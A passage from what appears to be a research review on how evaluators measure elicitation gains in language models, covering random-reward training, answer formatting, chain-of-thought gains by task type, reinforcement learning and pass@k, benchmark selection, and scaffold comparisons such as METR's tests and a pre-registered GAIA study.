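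In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random words and symbols. When they kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked final line, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no score rose above 23%. The model could not have learned to solve problems from questions that contained none, so the training must have made some existing behaviour more frequent. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce answers more reliably.

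### Recall, answer format or latent skill

Wu and colleagues attribute the MATH500 gain mainly to recall, while *Mirage or Method?* emphasises existing skill. Both could be right about the tests they used. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

The MATH500 results complicate the argument, because a gain can come from both format and recall if a better format makes memorised answers easier to retrieve. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with its official chat template, which wraps the question as a conversation, and 72.2% without it. Removing the template therefore helped about as much as training with random rewards did in *Spurious Rewards*, where the model's score rose from about 49% to about 71%. Removing it also made recall easier, raising the share of correct answers from 20.2% to 53.6%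 when the model was given only 60% of each question.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect of answer format on models trained with correct rewards. Some scoring programs look for the final answer inside a LaTeX box. Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that also accepts answers in ordinary text. Across four pairs of original and trained models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. By this measure, 82% of the gain came from moving answers into the box.

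That share depends heavily on the model and the scoring program. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models it was about 2%, because the original model already put its answers in the box when asked. On one set of outputs, the gain was 30.6 points with two public scoring programs and 1.0 with another. On ordinary mathematics questions, where the original and trained 7-billion-parameter models boxed nearly all their answers, programs that read only the box showed almost no format gain. Lyu's 82% therefore can't be applied to the MATH500 dispute.

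### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for a kind of test without using any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, give examples such as adding instruction data or question-and-answer templates to the training text. They regard this as legitimate, unlike leaking the test, but it distorts comparisons between models in a similar way.

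One study tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 outscored older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each task, using about 100,000 examples from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant.

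To check whether newer models had memorised the questions, one experiment presented the same questions in two forms. The questions came from ARC, which tests school science, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. In completion form, the score depends on which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. In multiple-choice form, the model is given all the options and picks one.

| Test | Gap in completion form (points) | Gap in multiple-choice form (points) | Multiple-choice gap after equal fine-tuning (points) |
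|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models led only in multiple-choice form. Memorised answers should have helped in both forms, so the models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests rather than more knowledgeable.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore propose giving every model the same task-specific fine-tuning before comparing them. Models with more training compute still scored higher after this adjustment, so it did not simply make them all equal, although the 600,000 mathematics examples may teach mathematics as well as familiarity with the test and so could erase real differences.

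A similar adjustment can test an elicitation gain. Lyu cites work in which Wang and Heckel adapted both original and further-trained models to a benchmark before comparing them, and the gap between them largely disappeared. The further training had mostly supplied task preparation that the original models lacked.

Older models often gained more than 10 points from the task-specific fine-tuning, while newer ones gained comparatively little. An evaluator who uses the older models' gains to predict a new model's headroom may overestimate it, because the developer may have already given the new model similar preparation.

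### Choosing a test for a reported gain

A gain on freshly written questions cannot come from recalling their answers, but the lack of a gain has several possible causes. Without its chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH500 and 7.0% on LiveMathBench, so the newer test is much harder as well as less contaminated. LiveMathBench also has only 100 questions. At a score of about 20%, the difference between two independent measurements would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, so an evaluator could easily miss a real gain of 5 points. An evaluator can learn more by writing several hundred new questions that match the old ones in type and difficulty, then comparing the method's gain on each set.

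Paraphrasing a test problem keeps its difficulty nearly constant, but a model that has memorised the original answer may still get it right. Evaluators therefore also need to change something that alters the answer, such as the numbers. Changing the answer format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, instead tests whether a gain depends on familiarity with the format.

Tests newer than a model's training data protect well against memorised questions, although examiners may reuse older problems. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base could not complete any AIME'25 question exactly from its first 60%, but a model trained after people posted those questions online might be able to.

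Comparing model families can reveal that a gain depends on one developer's training data. The Qwen result first looked suspicious when random rewards failed to improve Llama on mathematics. But Llama was also worse at mathematics, so the families differed in both contamination and skill. Saved copies of one model, like those Mao and colleagues used, allow a closer comparison because they share the same design, but few developers release them. For a closed model, an outside evaluator usually has to rely on new questions and altered versions of old ones.

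## Which tasks and difficulty levels the gains come from

A gain that persists on newly written questions may still apply only to some kinds of task. Researchers publish many results on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Evaluators often worry more about tasks that take many steps, that models rarely complete, or that are hard to grade.

### Chain-of-thought gains by type of task

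Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, pooled published results on chain-of-thought prompting. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared this prompting with a request for the answer alone, giving 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

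They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. "Soft reasoning" in the table means questions that need common sense and several inferences, such as working out where a character in a story will look for an object.

| Type of task | Answer alone | Chain of thought | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
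| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Even the gain on knowledge questions came largely from mathematics. On MMLU, up to 95% of it came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

The new runs confirmed the published pattern, and the gain on mathematics was more than twice the published average. The models and datasets differed, so the sizes of the gains are only loosely comparable, but there is no sign that published results overstate this method's benefit. One likely reason is that Sprague and colleagues counted every paper that reported the comparison, including papers whose authors were studying something else and had no stake in the result. They also used each paper's best direct-answer prompt, which avoids weak baselines.

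A reader could still be badly misled by assuming that the mathematics gain applies elsewhere. Fine-tuning gave Google's Minerva similarly uneven gains.

### Models that reason without being asked

The flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users can no longer turn this off. The measured gain from reasoning therefore depends on how testers obtain direct answers as a baseline. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two such baselines. In the "requested" baseline, the prompt asks for the final answer without any working. In the "forced" baseline, the tester writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cuts the reply off after at most 16 tokens, or a few words.

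Many models reasoned even when asked for only an answer. On MATH500, 29 open-weight models gave long answers to 43% of these requests, and about two-thirds of the long answers in a sample contained a reasoning step. The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by 2.7 points compared with requesting an answer alone, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing one. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the requests for an answer alone. If those answers already had the full benefit of reasoning, the gain from the other 21% would be 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

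Both figures can be right for different evaluators. An evaluator whose test lets the model write freely has already captured most of the gain, while one whose test accepts only a few words could be missing 16 points. In 16 of 20 published comparisons, the model was free to reason in the baseline, so published gains may understate the gain for an evaluator who cuts answers short.

The choice of baseline also affects predictions for stronger models. On MATH500, each extra point of baseline accuracy was associated with 1.07 more points of gain under the forced baseline but 0.03 under the requested baseline. In about one in five pairs of models, switching baselines reversed which model gained more.

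Reasoning prompts can also lower scores on hard tasks. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning at several levels of difficulty, reports that such a prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level, but that most open-weight models lost 14 to 27 points at the top level. They lost points mainly because the reasoning used up space they needed for a correctly formatted answer. Mistral-7B's share of validly formatted answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. A longer limit might have recovered much of the loss, so these results are weak evidence that reasoning itself stops helping on hard problems.

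### Reinforcement learning and the starting success rate

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight. Training favours the answers that scored above the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the scores.

A model that solves a problem half the time produces a mixed group in 99% of cases. The figure is 83% for a success rate of 20%, 34% for 95%, 8% for 1% and less than 1% for 0.1%. This explains a rule of thumb in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, that reinforcement learning is useful mainly on problems the model already solves 20% to 80% of the time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) similarly found that training on medium-difficulty problems gave the best average results in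 all three of its model settings.

Standard methods can fail when the model never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes four methods that earned no reward on a synthetic task and never learned to solve it. All four worked when the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied the range in between with small models in a puzzle world. When the right action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. A run had a 50% chance of learning it when about 35 groups were expected to contain a success. With eight tries per group, that would take roughly 450 groups at a success rate of 1%, and 4,400 at 0.1%. These numbers are only illustrative, since the threshold depends on the model's size and the training settings, but they show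 why a short training run that brings no gain is poor evidence that a longer one would fail.

Large gains can occur on tasks where testers have seen no success. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) sorted 128 agent tasks by how often the model succeeded in 64 trials before training. On the 40 tasks with no successes, ordinary GRPO reached a success rate of 34.4%, and a new method, TriGRPO, reached 70.6%. On the 38 tasks with initial success rates above 20%, both methods reached 94.1%. A benchmark of only those easier tasks would have shown no difference between the methods. The model may still have been able to do some of the 40 tasks before training, since a task with no successes in 64 trials could have a true success rate as high as 4.6%.

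### Single-try accuracy and pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers average it over all the problems in a test and use a large k, such as 256, to estimate how many problems a model can solve at all.

Training can move pass@1 (single-try accuracy) and pass@k in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model has a 10% chance of solving each in one try. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@50 is 99.5%. If training raises the chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@50 falls to 50%.

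Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems they had kept out of its training.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
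| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B could solve 23 of the 30 problems on AIME'24. A version trained with reinforcement learning could solve 19, all of them among those 23.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 tries per problem, enough for blind guessing to include the right answer 64% of the time. They therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for five of the six clear cases from the base model and for four of six from the trained model. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests.

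In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by training three models and testing each on four sets of mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose in all 12 cases, while pass@k at 256 or 1,024 tries fell in ten. The gains came mostly from problems the base model was already likely to solve. Learning to solve these made correct solutions to other problems less likely. On the Minerva test, for example, Qwen2.5-Math gradually switched from writing code to solving problems in ordinary language, even though code had worked better.

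Some of the gain in pass@1 comes from models finishing their answers within the token limit more often. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 reinforcement learning models with the reasoning models they started from. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, 82% of the change in score came from how often the model finished. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the original models 44%, but the original models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Raising the limit could therefore have produced that gain without any training. When the original model already had enough tokens, training mostly made it more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve.

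### Problems that the base model never solved

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable early in training, but pass@256 fell because a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME'25, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger tests, the refined version raised it by at most 0.4 points.

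Shrinkage doesn't always happen, even with ordinary training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) reports a run in which pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger increase. Across five models, its method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. However, each of the method's three rounds begins with a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The gain still matters for safety margins, because outsiders could also write or buy a few dozen worked solutions.

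Chance makes newly solved problems look more common than they are. If the original model solves a problem once in 500 tries on average, it will still fail 256 tries in a row 60% of the time, and the trained model may then solve the problem by luck. Yang allowed for this by subtracting the problems that only the original model solved. Newly solved problems then added a net 2.1 points at most on any test. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that the trained model had solved but the original had failed in all eight tries. After more tries and a reading of the solutions, only five still looked like evidence of new physics ability.

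These results suggest that reinforcement learning with ordinary settings mostly increases how often a model produces solutions it could already find, and can add a few new ones. The mathematics studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the much larger training runs at leading developers may add more new solutions.

A model's pass@256 before training may matter more to an evaluator than this dispute. On the competition problems, 450 steps of training closed less than a third of the gap between Qwen2.5-7B's original pass@1 and its original pass@256. Anyone who can run the model many times and recognise a correct answer could gain the rest, which pass@1 doesn't show.

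### What five points mean

A gain in percentage points means different things at different starting scores. Alternatives include the share of errors removed and the change in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. A score of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% has odds of 19 to 1.

| Change in score | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Change in log-odds |
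|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 5% | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |

The same method can look strong or weak depending on the scale used to measure its gains. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 20.7 points on MATH500 (from 59.7% to 80.4%) and by 7.2 points on AIME'25 (from 7.0% to 14.1%). The first gain is nearly three times the second in points, but the two are much closer in log-odds, at 1.02 and 0.79.

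The best scale depends on the purpose. A user who runs each task once cares about the gain in percentage points. Log-odds may be better for predicting gains at other difficulty levels, but only if a method shifts easy and hard tasks by similar amounts on that scale, which researchers have to check each time.

If a method adds 0.75 to the log-odds of success on every task, it will raise a task with a 1% success rate to 2.1%, a 50% task to 67.9% and a 95% task to 97.6%. Suppose a test has 30 tasks at 1%, 40 at 50% and 30 at 95%. The average gain is 8.3 points. Dropping the easiest and hardest tasks because they don't separate the models more than doubles the gain, to 17.9 points. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty is sensible for detecting a difference, but the resulting figure overstates the gain on easier and harder tasks. An evaluator who added 17.9 points to a dangerous task with a 1%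 success rate would predict 19%, but the actual rate would be 2.1%.

Floors cause the opposite error. If a model has a 1% success rate on 100 tasks, a method that doubles that rate would on average produce two successes instead of one, which is indistinguishable from luck. A multiple-choice test has a higher floor, because guessing earns points. In the tests by Sprague and colleagues, the 14 models averaged about 24% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, both with and without chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than guessing and scored within 3 points of the much weaker Llama 2 7B. This suggests that the questions were hard and that the test setup was also faulty. Whatever the cause, the result cannot show whether chain of thought helps on such questions.

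When a model scores near the maximum on a benchmark, both losses and gains are hard to detect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH500, and Chen and colleagues point out that this made the damage from overtraining hard to see. GRPO lowered pass@256 by only 3.2 points on MATH500, compared with 6.6 on AIME'25.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Authors who can choose which benchmarks to report can make an ordinary method look like the best one. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its rival, so each has a 50% chance of scoring higher on any benchmark. If the authors try ten independent benchmarks, there is a 95% chance that their method scores higher on at least three, and they can report only those three. Against four equally good rivals, the chance of coming first on at least three of ten is still 32%. Results on related benchmarks tend to be correlated, which would lower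 both figures.

When the true effect differs between benchmarks, authors can report a larger gain without relying on luck, by choosing which benchmarks to include. Sprague and colleagues published their full results, which show what selective authors could have reported. MuSR is a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. Averaged over the 14 models, chain of thought added 8.5 points on the part about where people will look for objects, but lowered scores by 2.6 points on the part about assigning people to teams. Among the tests of common sense, it added 4.3 points on StrategyQA and lowered scores by 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA. StrategyQA's designers had built it from questions that need several steps, which made it likely to favour chain of thought.

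The same selection could affect the dispute over pass@k. In two of the 12 comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues, pass@k rose after ordinary training, by 2.9 points on AIME'24 with one model and by 1.5 points on the Minerva test with another. A paper that reported only those two results would seem to refute the finding that coverage shrinks.

Choosing individual problems has a similar effect. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems on which a method succeeded after two other models had failed in 16 tries each. The method's accuracy on them was 9.4% in the original 16 tries, but 3.6% in a new test with 256 tries. Because of this bias, the paper does not count these problems as evidence of new ability. If a paper reported only the original successes, readers could not correct for the bias.

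### Rare, long and hard-to-grade tasks

Gains on published benchmarks are a poor guide to gains on tasks where success is rare. One method will usually add few percentage points on these tasks, and a short training run may add none. But repeated tries can make up for a low success rate. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 independent tries. An attacker can use this when a failed try uses few resources and success is obvious, as when a program gives access to a locked system. It helps much less if a failed try raises an alarm.

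Small improvements in reliability can have a large effect on long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this with a multiplicative barrier, meaning that the chance of completing a chain of steps is the product of the chances for each step. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 50-step task about once in 70,000 tries. At 95% per step, it will succeed 7.7% of the time. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore enable a model to complete a task that seemed unsolvable. A 15-point gain on a short benchmark would greatly understate this change. The barrier would have less effect on a model that notices and corrects its mistakes.

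Less evidence is available for hard-to-grade tasks, and the results vary more between models. Sprague and colleagues included one test of free-form writing and problem-solving, BiGGen Bench, in which another language model grades the responses. Asking models to plan before responding raised the average share of good responses by less than a point. For individual models, the effect ranged from a gain of 12.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a loss of 23.7 for Qwen 2 7B. An evaluator who looked only at the average could dismiss a method that works well on the strongest models. Outsiders would also benefit less from two of the most effective ways to raise mathematics scores, picking the best of many tries and rewarding correct work during training, because both are hard to do without a reliable way to check answers.

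## Scaffold comparisons that report failures as well as gains

Most reports of a new scaffold come from people who built one that works. A few teams have also published results for scaffolds that made no difference or lowered the score, which lets readers compare the average gain with the best one.

### GPT-4 before and after METR's improvements

METR published an early comparison of this kind in March 2024. The models are long out of date, but METR measured both OpenAI's improvements to GPT-4 and METR's own on the same 195 tasks. The tasks included repairing servers, copying a web game and answering hard science questions with web access.

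GPT-4's base model scored 5% in a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further, scored 30% in the same scaffold. METR then added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images, and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one of the eight, and the score rose to 38%.

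That last increase was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of 6 points, so if their errors are independent, the true gain could be from about zero to 16 points. OpenAI's training had added about three times as much as METR's work, an increase roughly equal to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's score dramatically once the developer has trained the model competently for such work.

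METR also tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting). Both did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model. If METR had used either as its baseline, its improvements would have looked more valuable.

METR listed several reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks of suitable difficulty, and for some groups of tasks it ran an agent first and kept the group only if the agent sometimes succeeded, which tends to raise the average gain. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. Better prompts might have narrowed the gap between the base model and the finished model, though they would not have affected the 8 points that METR added later.

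The estimates could also be too low. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered fewer methods than full access would have. METR had not tried some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. Hacking tasks made up only 2% of the total score, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how much the same tools would have helped with network intrusion.

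### Claude Code on CORE-Bench

A much larger gain appeared in December 2025 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team runs many models in the same scaffolds so that readers can compare them fairly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold for this benchmark. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The team checked this over three days and measured 78%.

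The score then rose to 95% when the team regraded the same work, accepting eight answers that the scoring program had marked wrong and removing one task because its data was no longer online. The program had rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences, and some questions had more than one valid reading. These 17 points are a grading correction, not an elicitation gain. The team gave no regraded score for CORE-Agent, so the difference between 42% and 95% should not be treated as the effect of Claude Code.

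Grading errors can still hide ability from an evaluator. When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20% and few of the errors were noticeable. The errors became noticeable when Opus 4.5 started solving tasks by correct methods the designers had not expected. An evaluator who switched to the better scaffold but trusted the scoring program would still have underestimated the model by 17 points.

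The team also gave results for three other Claude models, all under the original grading.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | just over 41% | almost −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

The average change is about 15 points, less than half the gain for Opus 4.5. Luck can explain some of the smaller differences. A score of 95% with two failures implies a test of about 40 tasks, so the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of 10 or 11 points. Opus 4.5's gain is more than three standard errors. The loss for Opus 4.1 is at most one, so it is only weak evidence that Claude Code was worse for that model.

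The team was unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered a stronger one. Tuning doesn't explain the pattern very well, since Sonnet 4.5 gained only 4 points more than Sonnet 4. The second explanation fits the odd result that Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below its predecessor in CORE-Agent.

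### Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks

In February 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programming, and found no gain in time horizon for either model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

METR normally uses one of two general scaffolds, Triframe or a version of ReAct. In Triframe, the model gives itself advice before each action, then proposes several possible actions and rates them, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, but with a better tool for editing files. In Claude Code, the main agent can also start helper agents to search files or plan. Codex and Claude Code both come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list.

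To compare two scaffolds, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, very close to the 50% expected if the two were equal. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests that Codex was worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Neither percentage rules out a moderate gain, because noisy measurements of two unequal scaffolds can also produce a nearly even split.

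METR tried to give the companies' scaffolds a fair chance by looking for tasks on which they did much worse than its own and checking the records for technical faults. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. Opus 4.5 still seemed to be improving in Claude Code at its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR raised the limit to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

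Some of the failures came from using these scaffolds without a person present. GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 discovered at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. On another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs it used most of those queries in a script that did not print the results. METR thought that a few extra instructions, such as not to give up early, might moderately improve the scores. It also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had specialised for Codex, might do better, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

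### Two results for the same model

Claude Code added 36 points to Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench but produced no measurable gain on METR's tasks. The tasks and units of measurement differed, but the baselines probably mattered more. The CORE-Bench baseline, CORE-Agent, suited Opus 4.5 so badly that it scored lower than an older model. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that the reverse is true of GPT-5, so each company's scaffold was compared with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit its model better.

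Picking the better of two measured baselines slightly inflates the baseline's score by chance, by about half a standard deviation if the two are equally good. That could hide a small gain from Claude Code but not one comparable to the gain on CORE-Bench.

Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, ReAct and Claude Code on both sets of tasks would test this explanation. If ReAct also scored close to 78% on CORE-Bench, most of the 36-point gain would be due to CORE-Agent lowering the original score. The gain was still real for the leaderboard team, which had been using CORE-Agent. An evaluator who already used a scaffold like METR's should not add 36 points to a score, or even the average of 15.

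### A pre-registered comparison on GAIA

Starace pre-registered the comparison of scaffolds on GAIA in May 2026, publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting data. The study used ReAct and two other scaffolds. In the Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold, the same model plans, acts and reviews the result under separate instructions. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without tools and then follows it. Each model made three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2).

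Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. All 348 missing runs involved Anthropic's models, and 345 were in the two scaffolds with a planning step. Most failed after Anthropic's service returned an error code that its software library did not recognise. The table counts every missing run as a failure, as Starace did in the primary analysis.

| Model | Level 1: ReAct | Level 1: Planner-Actor-Rater | Level 1: planner-executor | Level 2: ReAct | Level 2: Planner-Actor-Rater | Level 2: planner-executor |
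|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 22.6% | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 76.1% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The table contains 20 comparisons of a planning scaffold with ReAct. The average change is a gain of 3 points, and the largest gain is 17, for Gemini at Level 2. Four comparisons are losses, including one of 23 points. If Starace had published only the eleven gains of at least 5 points, the average would have been 9 points instead of 3.

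The gaps of 28 and 14 points mentioned earlier are both for Opus at Level 2, and neither is quite right. The software error spoiled 43 of Opus's 258 Planner-Actor-Rater runs at this level. Counting them all as failures gives 14 points, which is too low because many would have succeeded. Excluding them gives 28 points, but only by assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, 84% of the time. The error tended to occur after the software removed old material from a long record, so the lost runs may have involved harder questions. If they had succeeded only as often as ReAct's runs, 56% of the time, the gap would be about 23 points.

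Excluding the spoiled runs has the opposite effect at Level 1, where ReAct had been Opus's best scaffold, and shrinks that gap from 13 points to 3. Across all 20 comparisons, excluding them raises the average gain from 3 points to 8.

A difference in tools may explain much of the 28-point gap. Starace had planned to give every scaffold the same tools, but ReAct kept its original set, which lacked a text editor and had a web browser instead of the search tool that the other two had. With the spoiled runs excluded, Opus scored 84% and 82% at Level 2 in the two planning scaffolds, which shared the same tools, and 56% in ReAct. Replacing a browser with a search tool still counts as elicitation, but an evaluator who already provides search should not expect another 28 points from adding a planner.

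### What happened to the hypotheses

Starace's least demanding prediction was that the best and worst scaffolds would differ by at least 10 points for at least one model at Level 1. Haiku's 23-point gap confirmed it. But that gap came entirely from the planner-executor scaffold, which halved Haiku's score, while the Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold only matched ReAct. Because the prediction was about differences between scaffolds, it could come true without any gain over the usual baseline.

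A second prediction, that the most capable models would depend less on their scaffold, failed. Once the spoiled runs were excluded, Opus had the largest gap of any model at Level 2. The three Claude models did follow the predicted order at Level 1, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. An evaluator who tested only the easier Level 1 questions might have concluded that scaffolds hardly matter for the strongest Claude model.

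Starace also expected the Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold to beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2, it clearly helped the Claude models when Starace excluded the spoiled runs. For Gemini and GPT-5.5, the gains of 6 and 2 points were too small to distinguish from chance.

The prediction that planning first would help on questions with attached documents also failed. Of ten combinations of model and level, one supported it, four contradicted it and five were inconclusive. The one favourable result disappeared after Starace excluded the spoiled runs. The test was weak because only 16 questions had such attachments, and at Level 2 Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all of these correctly with ReAct, while Haiku did badly on them throughout.

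Besides the unequal tools and missing runs, Starace reported these departures from the plan:

- The models ran with their reasoning mode off, although the plan had specified reasoning. Pilot runs had shown that reasoning made costs unpredictable.
- Starace renamed the Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold, because it differed too much from METR's Triframe to keep the planned description "triframe-style".
- When a record grew beyond 200,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest tool results, but only in repeated runs of attempts that had failed.
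- Starace never submitted answers to GAIA's private test questions. The public questions have published answers, which the models may have memorised.

The study ran without reasoning mode, which limits how far its results apply to normal use. A separate planning step may help a model more when it can't reason at length before acting, so the gains could shrink with reasoning on. Readers can see this problem because the study's plan is public. If Starace had published only the finished study, running without reasoning would have looked like an ordinary design choice.

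### Telling an agent that the task is possible

In June 2026, researchers roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.6's scores on a set of optimisation tasks by changing its prompt and scaffold. The agent had to write instructions that would make a smaller model produce poems that a hidden judge, also a language model, would score highly. It could learn what scored well only by having poems scored, and the number of scores was limited. When allowed 10,000, the agent usually stopped long before using them all.

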